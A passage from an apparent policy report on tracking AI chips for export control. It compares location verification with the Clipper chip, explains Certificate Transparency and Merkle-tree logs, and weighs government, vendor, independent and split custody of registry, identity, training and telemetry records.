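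Clipper is mostly a poor comparison for a simple location check. It required two agencies to store secret keys that could decrypt other people's calls. A location server needs only the public key that matches the secret one inside each chip, so if the chipmaker keeps no copy of the secret keys, there is no store of them to steal. A thief who broke into the server would learn roughly where the chips were. The check would reveal nothing about what a customer was doing with a chip, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

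The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, gives this as one of three differences from Clipper. The other two are less convincing. One is that a location check needs only a software update, while Clipper needed new hardware. Software flaws are easier to fix, but a later update could also make the software collect more data. The other is that companies would control the process and report only confirmed problems, but the bill would also let the Commerce Department keep its own record of every covered chip's location.

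The Center for AI Safety also argues that a location check is a modest addition, because companies already collect power readings that could reveal training schedules. This is true, but it means that the same software may send both location and power data. Nvidia argued in 2025 that optional software under the user's control is not a backdoor. Unlike the Clipper chip, Fleet Intelligence cannot decrypt anything, but it will soon become mandatory for many foreign cloud companies, which will lose the choice that Nvidia said made such software acceptable.

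The comparison is strongest on foreign trust. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that a tracking mandate would appear to deepen US government control over American AI technology. The Malaysian company, like a German buyer of Clipper phones in 1994, would have to accept a system another country's government had designed for its own purposes. The German buyer could easily choose different encryption, while the Malaysian company has few alternatives to Nvidia's best chips. It will probably accept the checks for now, but it would have one more reason to switch if a non-US chipmaker caught up.

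## Certificate Transparency: public logs that expose tampering

Splitting a key among several holders stops any one of them from reading the records alone, but it does not show whether somebody has changed the records. Certificate Transparency, a well-tested system of public logs used in website security, lets outsiders detect when an operator alters or deletes an old entry.

### The false certificates of 2011

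When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that ties its domain name to a public key. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the domain. In 2011 browsers generally accepted a certificate for any site from any authority they trusted, so one careless authority could endanger every site.

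An intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but missed one for google.com. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reported in *Black Tulip* that attackers used this certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 Google users, almost all in Iran.

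DigiNotar kept the break-in secret and admitted it only after someone in Iran got a warning while logging in to Gmail and posted about it on a forum, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. DigiNotar had generally stored its log files on the servers that the intruder had taken over, and the investigators found evidence of tampering.

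### Logs, promises and monitors

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, proposed that authorities should publish every certificate they issue. The system now works like this:

1. The authority sends a draft of the certificate to several logs. The draft contains a deliberate flaw that makes browsers reject it, so nobody can use it to impersonate the site.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the draft within a fixed time, traditionally 24 hours.
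3. The authority puts these promises in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate if it has too few promises. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs, or three if the certificate lasts more than 180 days, and the logs must have at least two different operators.
5. Organisations called monitors download every new entry and look for certificates that the owner of a site did not request.

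The logs give a site's owner a chance to find false certificates, but do not prevent them. Under this system, Google could have seen DigiNotar's google.com certificate within about a day. In 2015 Google's monitor found an unauthorised google.com certificate from Symantec, then a large authority. Symantec had issued over 100 test certificates for 76 domains without their owners' permission, according to SSLMate, which runs a monitoring service. Browser makers later stopped trusting Symantec.

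### Proving that an entry is in the log

A monitor can download a whole log, but most people need a quicker way to check one entry, which the logs provide using hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. The logs use SHA-256, whose codes are 32 bytes long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 code, or to recover an unknown file from its code except by guessing.

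A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. In the tree below, each single letter is the hash of one log entry. AB is the hash of A and B joined, ABCD is the hash of AB and CD, and so on up to the root.

```
                 ABCDEFGH
            /                \
       ABCD                    EFGH
     /      \                /      \
  AB          CD          EF          GH
 /   \       /   \       /   \       /   \
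A     B     C     D     E     F     G     H
```

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed summary commits the operator to the exact contents of all eight entries.

Suppose someone has the third entry and wants proof that the log includes it. The operator sends three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. The person then

- hashes the entry to get C,
- combines C with D to get CD,
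- combines AB with CD to get ABCD, and
- combines ABCD with EFGH to get the root.

If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log. To fake a proof for a missing entry, a dishonest operator would need three hashes that led from that entry to the same root, which would mean finding two inputs with the same hash. The log also puts one marker in front of entries and another in front of pairs of hashes before hashing them, so nobody can pass off a hash from the middle of the tree as an entry.

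Each extra level doubles the number of entries but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so the proof for a log of a million entries takes

20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

### Proving that the log has only grown

A second kind of proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of ABCD and EF. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends ABCD, EF and GH.

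The auditor first combines ABCD with EF and checks that the result matches the old root. The auditor then combines EF with GH to get EFGH, and checks that ABCD combined with EFGH matches the new root. If both roots match, the first six entries have not changed. If the operator had altered the third entry in the meantime, ABCD would be different, and no set of hashes could produce both roots. For a log of a million entries, this proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

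Neither proof catches an operator who keeps two logs. To hide a false certificate for google.com, the operator could show Google a tree without it and the victim a tree with it. Each tree would only ever grow, so each would pass every check.

But the two versions have different roots, and the operator has signed both. Anyone who obtains two signed summaries with the same number of entries but different roots can prove that the operator cheated. Laurie and colleagues therefore wanted everyone who uses a log to exchange summaries, but they left the method for a later document.

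Browsers found comparison difficult because asking a log for proof about each certificate would tell the log's operator which sites the user visited. Google's *Opt-in SCT Auditing* describes a compromise in which Chrome sends Google a sample of the promises it sees, but only for users who have agreed to share extra security data. Kong (2026), in *CTng*, still considers the system vulnerable to an operator who keeps parallel versions of a log.

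Newer logs can use witnesses, outside organisations that check that each summary extends the last one they saw and then sign it. Users accept a summary only if enough witnesses have signed it. If a log has five witnesses and its users require three signatures, two conflicting summaries would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If users required only two, separate pairs of honest witnesses could sign conflicting summaries. The arithmetic resembles that of a key split among several holders, but witnesses do not need to be able to read the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* points out that witnesses do not check whether the entries are true.

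### When logs fail

Logs have failed fairly often, but rarely because of an attack. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025 and classed 16 as fatal to the log.

| Failure | Total | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Log never added entries it had promised to add | 6 | 6 |
| Log added entries late | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Log signed an inconsistent summary | 4 | 4 |
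| Lost data, an inconsistent entry or a compromised key | 3 | 3 |

Only one failure came from a security compromise. Most of the others came from software that accepted certificates faster than it could add them to the log, or from poorly suited databases.

Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) explains why websites kept working after a single wrong bit made a log unusable. In June 2021 a hardware fault or a cosmic ray changed one bit in an entry's hash in the Yeti 2022 log, and the operator then signed a summary that included the error. Ayer's monitor raised an alert because the root it calculated from 65,569,149 entries did not match the signed one. The operator could not find an entry to fit the wrong hash, and signing a corrected summary would have looked exactly like cheating. Websites were unaffected because their certificates also had promises from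 other logs.

In May 2020, an attacker may have obtained the signing key of a DigiCert log. O'Brien (2020) wrote in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome treated nearly all incidents as deliberate because it could not distinguish accidents from deliberate misbehaviour. Chrome retired the log, so certificates could no longer rely on it alone. Removing the log completely would have broken millions of certificates.

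DigiCert had worse trouble in March 2025, when three of its logs became overloaded. Its staff had set alarm thresholds too high and first learned of the problem when Google emailed them on 17 March that the logs were missing deadlines. They later found that one log had left out entries altogether. According to Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, DigiCert blamed "alert fatigue", gaps in training and unclear responsibility. All three logs had to close, but the outcome was much better than at DigiNotar because an outsider could see the failure without waiting for the company to admit it.

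A chip registry should expect similar failures. It could enter each record in two logs with different operators, and close a damaged log instead of trying to repair it.

### The move to newer formats

In 2025 log operators began switching to a format that is cheaper to run. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, was spending nearly $1 million a year on its old logs, each of which held 7 to 10 terabytes in a database. The new format stores the tree as ordinary files of 256 entries or hashes each, which a simple web server can send to anyone. Let's Encrypt's new logs also add each certificate to the tree before returning the promise to include it, so they can't miss the deadline for adding it.

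Let's Encrypt stopped adding certificates to its old-format logs at the end of November 2025 and planned to shut them down three months later. In March 2025, Chrome began accepting promises from new-format logs to include a certificate, but it initially required each certificate to have a promise from an old-format log as well (DeBlasio, 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*). Chrome has since dropped that requirement.

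The new logs have had problems too. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) reports that an operator retired one in September 2025 after a software bug put incorrect data in its tree. The monitoring service MerkleMap refused to support the new format, which shows that an operator that changes its format can lose some of the outsiders who check its work. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* also disputes the cost argument, estimating that a suitable database should cost no more than $200,000 a year.

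A larger change is due in 2027. An authority will sign the root of a tree that may contain millions of certificates, instead of signing each one, and each website will send browsers a proof that its certificate is in the tree. Google Chrome's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says this makes it impossible to issue a certificate without putting it in a public tree. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, plans to start issuing such certificates in early 2027 (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). A chip registry has no old browsers to support, so from the start it could require proof that a record is in the log, rather than a promise to add it.

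### Logging a chip without revealing it

A public log of chip records would give competitors and foreign intelligence services the information that the measures in earlier sections are meant to protect. The registry could instead keep the records private and log only a commitment to each one, a hash that fixes the record's contents without revealing them.

A plain hash of the record would be too easy to guess. Suppose a competitor knows the serial numbers of the hypothetical Malaysian cloud company's 16,000 accelerators and wants to find out who bought any of them. If there are 5,000 possible buyers and the sale took place on one of 365 days, the competitor has to try

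16,000 × 5,000 × 365 ≈ 29 billion combinations.

At a billion hashes a second, that takes about 29 seconds. The customer codes in the Consolidated Audit Trail would have the same weakness without their secret second step. Adding a random 32-byte value to each record before hashing it fixes this, because the competitor would also have to guess that value, which has 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

Suppose the Malaysian company sells one accelerator to a trading firm in Penang:

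1. The company writes a record with the chip's serial number, the seller, the buyer, the new site and the date. Both firms sign it.
2. The custodian adds a new random value and hashes the result to get the commitment.
3. The custodian stores the record and the random value privately. It adds the commitment to the log as entry 1,000,000 and signs the new root.
4. BIS, Nvidia and an outside monitor each check that the new log extends the old one. They add their signatures and keep a copy of the signed summary.
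5. The custodian sends both firms a receipt containing the record, the random value, the signed summary and the 640-byte proof.

A year later, the trading firm has smuggled the chip to Shenzhen and bribed a clerk at the custodian to replace the buyer's name with a university's. An inspector who hashes the altered record with its random value gets a code that does not match entry 1,000,000. If the clerk replaces the entry too, the root changes, and the custodian cannot prove that the log still extends the version that BIS, Nvidia and the monitor signed. The Malaysian company's receipt also shows what the record originally contained.

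The same method would expose an intruder who changed old entries for chips from "missing" to "verified". Signed copies of the summary have to be kept outside the custodian's control, because someone who can rewrite the only copy can also rewrite the log to match.

Commitments also let holders delete old data even though nobody can edit the log. Once every holder has destroyed its copies of a record and the record's random value, the hash that remains in the log is useless to a thief. The seller and the buyer should keep their receipts for the full retention period, so that the custodian cannot delete a record early to avoid an awkward check.

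Somebody also has to reject records that are not in the log, as browsers reject unlogged certificates. BIS could refuse new licences to a company that cannot produce receipts for its existing chips, and Nvidia could refuse to repair those chips. Neither penalty would deter a smuggler who never planned to buy again. Certificate Transparency has also given Google a lot of power over logs, since Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* lets Chrome remove any log "at any time, and for any reason". BIS would have similar power over a chip registry's log if refusing licences were the only means of enforcement.

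### Logging who looked at the records

A custodian could use a second append-only log for its own access records. Each time an official opened a file, the system would add a commitment to the official's name, the file, the reason and the time. An administrator who later tried to hide the access would have to change a log whose summary several outsiders had already signed.

This would improve on the audit logs inside agencies, which auditors often have to accept as supplied. It would not catch a search that the software never recorded, like those made through the FBI's filter. The software should therefore release a file only after the access log returns a proof that it contains the new entry. Auditors could then count the files opened and compare the total with the log.

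The auditors would need the underlying access records as well as the commitments. If a competitor learned of the start-up's plans, the auditors could list everyone who had opened the start-up's file and be confident that nobody had removed a name.

### What a log cannot show

A log can prove that a record has not changed since the custodian entered it, but not that the record was true. If the trading firm in Penang was a front for smugglers from the start, its signature would be genuine and the entry would pass all of the log's checks. A chip that nobody registered would not appear in the log. Location checks and inspections would still be needed to find false records and unregistered chips.

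The clerk could also leave the record of the first sale unchanged and add a false record of a second sale, from the trading firm to the university. Requiring both parties' signatures would make this harder, unless the clerk could forge the university's signature or register a false key in its name.

A custodian could also mislead an inspector with an outdated record. If the trading firm really did resell the chip, the custodian could show only the earlier sale, with a valid proof. The inspector could not find the later entry in the log, because all the commitments look like random numbers. To catch this, an auditor with access to every record would have to rebuild the current list of owners from the log and compare it with the list that inspectors use.

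A log also does not control who reads the underlying records. A clerk could copy the whole registry without changing any hash, and a court could order the custodian to hand it over. Protection against those risks has to come from encryption, access rules and the choice of custodian.

Even commitments reveal how many records the custodian adds and when. If 8,000 new entries appeared just after a cargo flight landed in Kuala Lumpur, a competitor might guess that somebody there had received 8,000 chips. The custodian could hide this by adding exactly 10,000 entries each day. On a day with 3,000 real records it would add 7,000 dummies, and on a day with 16,000 it would hold 6,000 for later. The log would grow by 3.65 million entries a year, far fewer than the 1.25 billion that one DigiCert log held in April 2025.

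Dummy entries would also let a dishonest custodian log two versions of the same sale, describe one as a dummy and later present whichever version suited it. To prevent this, an auditor would have to see the data behind every entry, including the dummies, soon after the custodian added it.

### Why certificates could be public

A website shows its certificate to every visitor, so publishing it in a log usually discloses little new information, though a domain name can reveal an unannounced product. Google's *Certificate Transparency* explains that Chrome still does not let certificate authorities hide domain names from the logs. Hiding them would make it much harder for site owners to spot certificates they had not requested.

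Most chip records have to stay secret, because a full set would help both spies and smugglers. But the custodian could safely publish its signed summaries.

Another difference is that a false certificate harms the domain's owner, who therefore has a reason to search the logs, while a false chip record may benefit the company it names. The smuggler who wrote the record will not report it, and outside monitors could not make up for this because they would see only cryptographic commitments.

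Some false records, however, name an innocent company that would want to know. The custodian could send every registered owner a quarterly list of the chips in its name, with a proof for each. The university would then see an accelerator it had never bought and could report it before an inspector came looking for it.

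## How the custody models compare

A tamper-evident log can show that someone changed a record, but someone still has to keep the records and decide who may read them. Researchers who want governments to monitor compute disagree about who should do this, and several leave the choice open.

### What researchers have proposed

The simplest proposals have a regulator hold the data. Scher and Thiergart would have owners register their chips and locations with "a central regulator". They rate this as highly feasible within a year. The research group Convergence Analysis suggested in 2024 that BIS run such a registry. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so BIS could get most manufacturing records from two or three companies. But the group thought BIS might lack the money to enforce the rules, and expected allied governments to object to American surveillance if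 BIS also tracked sales between foreign companies.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) makes a fuller case for government custody, although it proposes a registry of AI models, not chips. It warns that a private administrator would have conflicts of interest. It cites the credit-rating agencies, whose ratings contributed to the 2008 mortgage crisis, and Boeing, where investigators linked crashes to shortcomings in how the company certified its aircraft. These examples are less relevant to a custodian that only stores records, because the rating agencies and Boeing had to judge risks. The paper also argues that officials who run a registry will learn enough about AI to write better rules.

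An early article in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, did not settle who should hold a chip registry. The writer considered a government agency the "most plausible maintainer" but thought an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also do it. Developers would probably register training runs with the same body. That would help inspectors, but a single break-in could then reveal both where the chips were and what their owners planned to use them for.

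Heim and colleagues prefer to leave most records with cloud companies, which already have them. They see a weakness when a cloud company also develops AI or has close financial ties to a developer, because the cloud company and the developer would both gain from false reports. For these cases, they suggest outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection. For customers in allied countries, they suggest that American cloud companies could report to the customer's government, which would share some information with the United States.

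Some proposals divide the records between custodians. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an international body run the chip registry, cloud companies keep customer identity files, and certified third parties audit data centres. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) would let BIS, exporters or accredited auditors do the checks. They want private companies to do much of the work because they doubt that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS for 2027 would fully meet its needs. Before an inspection, a data centre would upload its inventory to a BIS platform or send it directly to an auditor, so the custodian could be either governmental or private. However, no system for accrediting auditors exists yet.

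*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) focuses on limiting the data any custodian receives. The paper warns that a central monitor would attract attackers even if it never misused its power. It recommends collecting only narrowly specified data, ideally with the chip owner's knowledge and consent. Chips could also enforce agreed rules themselves, so less data would have to leave the data centre.

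Dean Ball, a policy researcher, rejects this kind of monitoring for chips inside the United States. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that a chip able to examine its owner's computations would have a government-mandated security hole and possibly a surveillance backdoor. This is a weak objection to a list of who owns which chips. His argument about trust applies more widely. He warns that companies may withhold sensitive information from a regulator that could use it against them or pass it to another agency. He thinks companies would more readily trust a neutral private body, which he expects philanthropists to fund.

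### Four models and four risks

The table matches each model and risk with the most relevant case from earlier sections.

| Model | Breach | Insider abuse | Commercial misuse | Foreign demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government database | Severe: intruders took OPM's records on about 22 million people | Severe: FBI staff made more than 278,000 improper searches | Possible: BIS's 2024 proposal would have let officials use developers' plans to decide which models to support | Strong against foreign courts, but European bank customers had little control over the SWIFT messages the US Treasury obtained |
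| Vendor records | Severe: thieves copied call records of nearly all AT&T's mobile customers | Severe: a Twitter manager looked up a critic's details for Saudi Arabia | Likely without strict rules: the European Commission's preliminary view was that Amazon used sellers' data to compete with them | Weak: Microsoft could not guarantee that it would never pass French data to foreign authorities |
| Independent custodian | Serious: the IAEA found that Iran had collected its confidential documents | Serious: American spies reportedly worked undercover on UNSCOM's teams | Possible: exchanges that compete for trading own the CAT | Strong against courts if a treaty grants immunity, as it does for the IAEA |
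| Split custody | Good in storage: half of a Clipper key told a thief nothing | Partial: a false police certificate could have obtained both halves of a Clipper key | Unlikely: neither of Clipper's key holders sold phone services | Weak if the holders share a government, as Clipper's did |

The evidence for split custody is the weakest, because it comes from a phone system that hardly anyone used. The other models all have a poor record on breaches and insider abuse. The choice of custodian affects these risks less than it affects commercial misuse and foreign demands, because it determines who could profit from the records and which courts could order their release.

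In several of the breaches, the custodian let one password or key open far too many records. At Microsoft and DigiNotar, outsiders noticed failures that the custodian had missed. Some custodians kept records longer than they needed them, as CISA did with the names of vetted chemical workers. A new custodian could repeat these mistakes unless the law limited what each login could open, gave outsiders a way to check on the custodian and set deletion dates.

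The cases differ most in how sensitive the records were and whether the custodian could gain from them. Certificate logs contain little secret information, and an escrow agent for domain names has no business use for the deposits. Amazon had confidential sales figures from sellers it competed with, and Europol could benefit from the requests it approved.

The most worrying arrangement is detailed telemetry held by a company that sells chips, rents them out or trains models. A chip's serial number and location are less sensitive, and an organisation with no stake in the market would gain little from them. Different records may therefore need different custodians.

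### How much splitting a key helps

An example with invented numbers shows when split custody is worth the trouble. Suppose each holder has a 3% chance of a breach each year and is unavailable 5% of the time because of technical faults or refusals to cooperate. The example also assumes that holders fail independently, so a breach at one does not make a breach at another more likely.

With a single holder, the chance of at least one breach in ten years is

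1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

If three holders each keep a full copy, a thief needs to break into only one of them. The chance of that in a single year is

1 − 0.97³ ≈ 8.7%.

Now suppose that the records are encrypted and each holder has one share of the key, with any two shares enough to rebuild it. Even a thief who already has the encrypted records must break into at least two holders. There are three ways for exactly two holders to suffer a breach, and one way for all three to do so, so the yearly chance is

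(3 × 0.03² × 0.97) + 0.03³ ≈ 0.26%.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that a thief can read the records | Chance that the records are unavailable when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 3% | 5% |
| Three full copies | 8.7% | 0.01% |
| Key split, any two of three shares | 0.26% | 0.7% |
| Key split, all three shares | 0.003% | 14% |

Requiring all three shares protects best against theft, but it lets any one holder block an investigation. Requiring only two of the three keeps the records safer and more often available than a single holder would.

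The 0.26% figure also assumes that a share stolen one year is useless the next. The holders can ensure this by replacing their shares every year without changing the key. In the example of points on a line, they would draw a new line through the same key and destroy the old points. The risk over ten years would then be about 2.6%. If they never replaced the shares, a thief could combine one stolen in the second year with another stolen in the seventh, and the ten-year risk would be about 17%.

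A common weakness would remove most of the benefit. Suppose all three holders use software from the same supplier, and each year there is a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes every share. The yearly risk becomes

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0026) ≈ 1.3%,

and most of it now comes from the supplier. Using five holders and requiring any three shares would reduce the risk from separate breaches to about 0.03%, but the total would still be just over 1%. Choosing different software would help much more than adding holders.

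A court can also compel all the holders to hand over their data if they are all within its jurisdiction. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) proposes dividing data among several large cloud companies, and assumes that enough of them will be honest because collusion would badly damage their reputations. This assumption is reasonable for secret collusion, but if all the companies were American, a US judge could order each of them to produce its share, and obeying would harm their reputations much less.

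### Registry entries

An independent custodian should keep the registry entries for the hypothetical Malaysian cloud company's 16,000 accelerators, and both BIS and the Malaysian regulator should be able to search them. Regulators need to check the entries routinely for duplicates and missing chips, so requiring two key holders to approve every search would be impractical. An append-only log would stop either government from quietly changing an entry. BIS should keep its investigation notes elsewhere, because they show which missing chips it has noticed, and smugglers would want that information most.

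The main objection is that BIS will already have much of this information from its licences and sales reports. A second database would cost more and give thieves another target. If each database had a 3% yearly chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 5.9%.

The two databases would differ, however. BIS's licence and export records show cumulative shipments, not what each site has now, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. An independent registry would add resales and moves within Malaysia, which local companies might report more willingly to a body that the United States did not control. If Congress wanted a registry within a year, BIS would probably have to run it at first, and the law should set a date for BIS to hand it over and delete its own copy.

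### Customer identity files

The Malaysian company should keep its customers' identity files and release a named customer's file only when the law requires it. It needs the files for billing, and a central copy would create a second place where the same passports and bank details could be exposed. If BIS wanted the start-up's file, it would normally ask the Malaysian authorities to obtain it, much as Heim and colleagues suggest for allied countries. The November rule on remote access would remain an exception for large Chinese-owned customers.

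This arrangement relies on a company to investigate the customers who pay it. Banks have the same conflict of interest, and the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for systemic failures in its customer checks, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Outside auditors could recheck a random sample of the Malaysian company's files, but they would need access to the original documents and would add to its costs.

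Investigations would also be slower. An official following a chain of shell companies through three countries might have to wait for a separate legal request in each, while a central database could show the connection in seconds. This delay would hurt export control, but it could be worth accepting for the bank and the research groups that rent a few hundred chips. Large customers, however, should have to confirm their ownership before they get access, as the November rule already requires.

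### Training reports

A government should hold reports on large training runs, because someone with the power to intervene has to read them. If Malaysia required reports on runs above 10²⁵ operations, the start-up would send its report to the Malaysian regulator. The report should cover the amount of compute, the dates and the results of safety tests. It should leave out the start-up's detailed security plans and its schedule for the next six months, which would be more useful to a thief or a competitor than to a safety inspector.

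Ball would object that developers will tell a regulator as little as they can, and that legislatures often fail to fund the agencies they create. O'Gara and colleagues add that even the fear of leaks could make developers race to stay ahead of their competitors. These are good reasons to keep the reports short and limit who can read them.

Those are weaker reasons for giving the reports to a private body. Under Ball's plan, developers could choose among several private overseers, which might compete for their business by asking fewer questions. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the government would authorise and supervise the overseers. But if a test showed that the start-up's model could help someone make a biological weapon, a private overseer would still have to pass the result to a government that could act on it. Ball's approach seems better suited to helping companies share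 safety techniques, since they may fear that sharing them directly would break competition law.

### Location checks

Independent operators should run the servers that time the chips' replies, and should send the registry's custodian only the time of each check and whether the chip passed. BIS would receive the failures that the Malaysian company could not explain within a fixed period. Nvidia should not run the only servers, because it has a commercial interest in reporting few missing chips.

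Several operators would be safer than one. O'Gara and colleagues describe how attackers could flood a server with traffic or tamper with its clock. They also note that one published method still works when a certain share of the servers are compromised.

These checks would help detect replicas that human inspectors can miss. In a 2026 case described by Avellar and Grunewald, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly put non-working replicas in the chips' place, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. A replica cannot sign a reply with the real chip's secret key, so it would have failed a location check unless someone had extracted that key.

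The drawback is that responsibility becomes unclear. If 500 chips stopped responding, the Malaysian company could blame the timing servers, their operators could blame the network, and Nvidia could point out that it had sold the chips months earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes holding the latest recorded owner responsible for a diverted chip. Here that is the Malaysian company, which would then have a strong reason to guard its chips and keep the registry up to date.

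The rule does not settle who should pay for a false alarm. If a faulty server marked the 500 chips as missing and BIS delayed the company's next shipment, the company could lose customers through no fault of its own. The server's operator should be liable for careless errors, and BIS should send an inspector before it penalises anyone.

### Telemetry

The Malaysian company should keep its detailed telemetry and share only hardware faults with Nvidia, unless its customers agree to more. Its engineers need recent readings to repair machines, so a split key can protect only the archive. After a week, for example, the company could encrypt the readings, delete the readable copy and destroy its copy of the key. The Malaysian regulator, BIS and an independent auditor would each hold a share of the key, and any two together could open one month of one customer's readings under a court order. The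 company would delete the archive after 90 days unless a court ordered it to keep specified readings.

The company would also send each large customer's monthly computing total to the registry's custodian, under a code instead of a name, to help expose training runs split between cloud companies. Heim and colleagues would have cloud companies estimate both a customer's total computing and its speed, because a developer could start a run with one company and move to another before reaching a threshold. They think evasion would be hardest for the largest models. If regulators set the threshold just above today's models, a developer training the next generation might have to split the run among more than ten cloud companies to stay below it at each one.

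This is the most complicated of the five arrangements, and the case against it is strong. The company could falsify its readings before encrypting them, leaving the three key holders to protect false data. Paying the key holders would add to the cost. An official who feared that a dangerous model was already in training would lose time finding a judge and two key holders, while a live feed to a government database might have alerted the official days earlier.

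Chips that enforce a computing limit themselves would avoid much of this delay and, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, would also reduce the need to share data. But whoever set the limit could stop the start-up's work, which is a greater power than reading its telemetry. Split custody is more cautious, provided the holders have an emergency procedure and inspectors can check the readings against something the company does not control. For example, a meter on the data centre's power supply would show if the company had reported 10,000 busy chips as idle.
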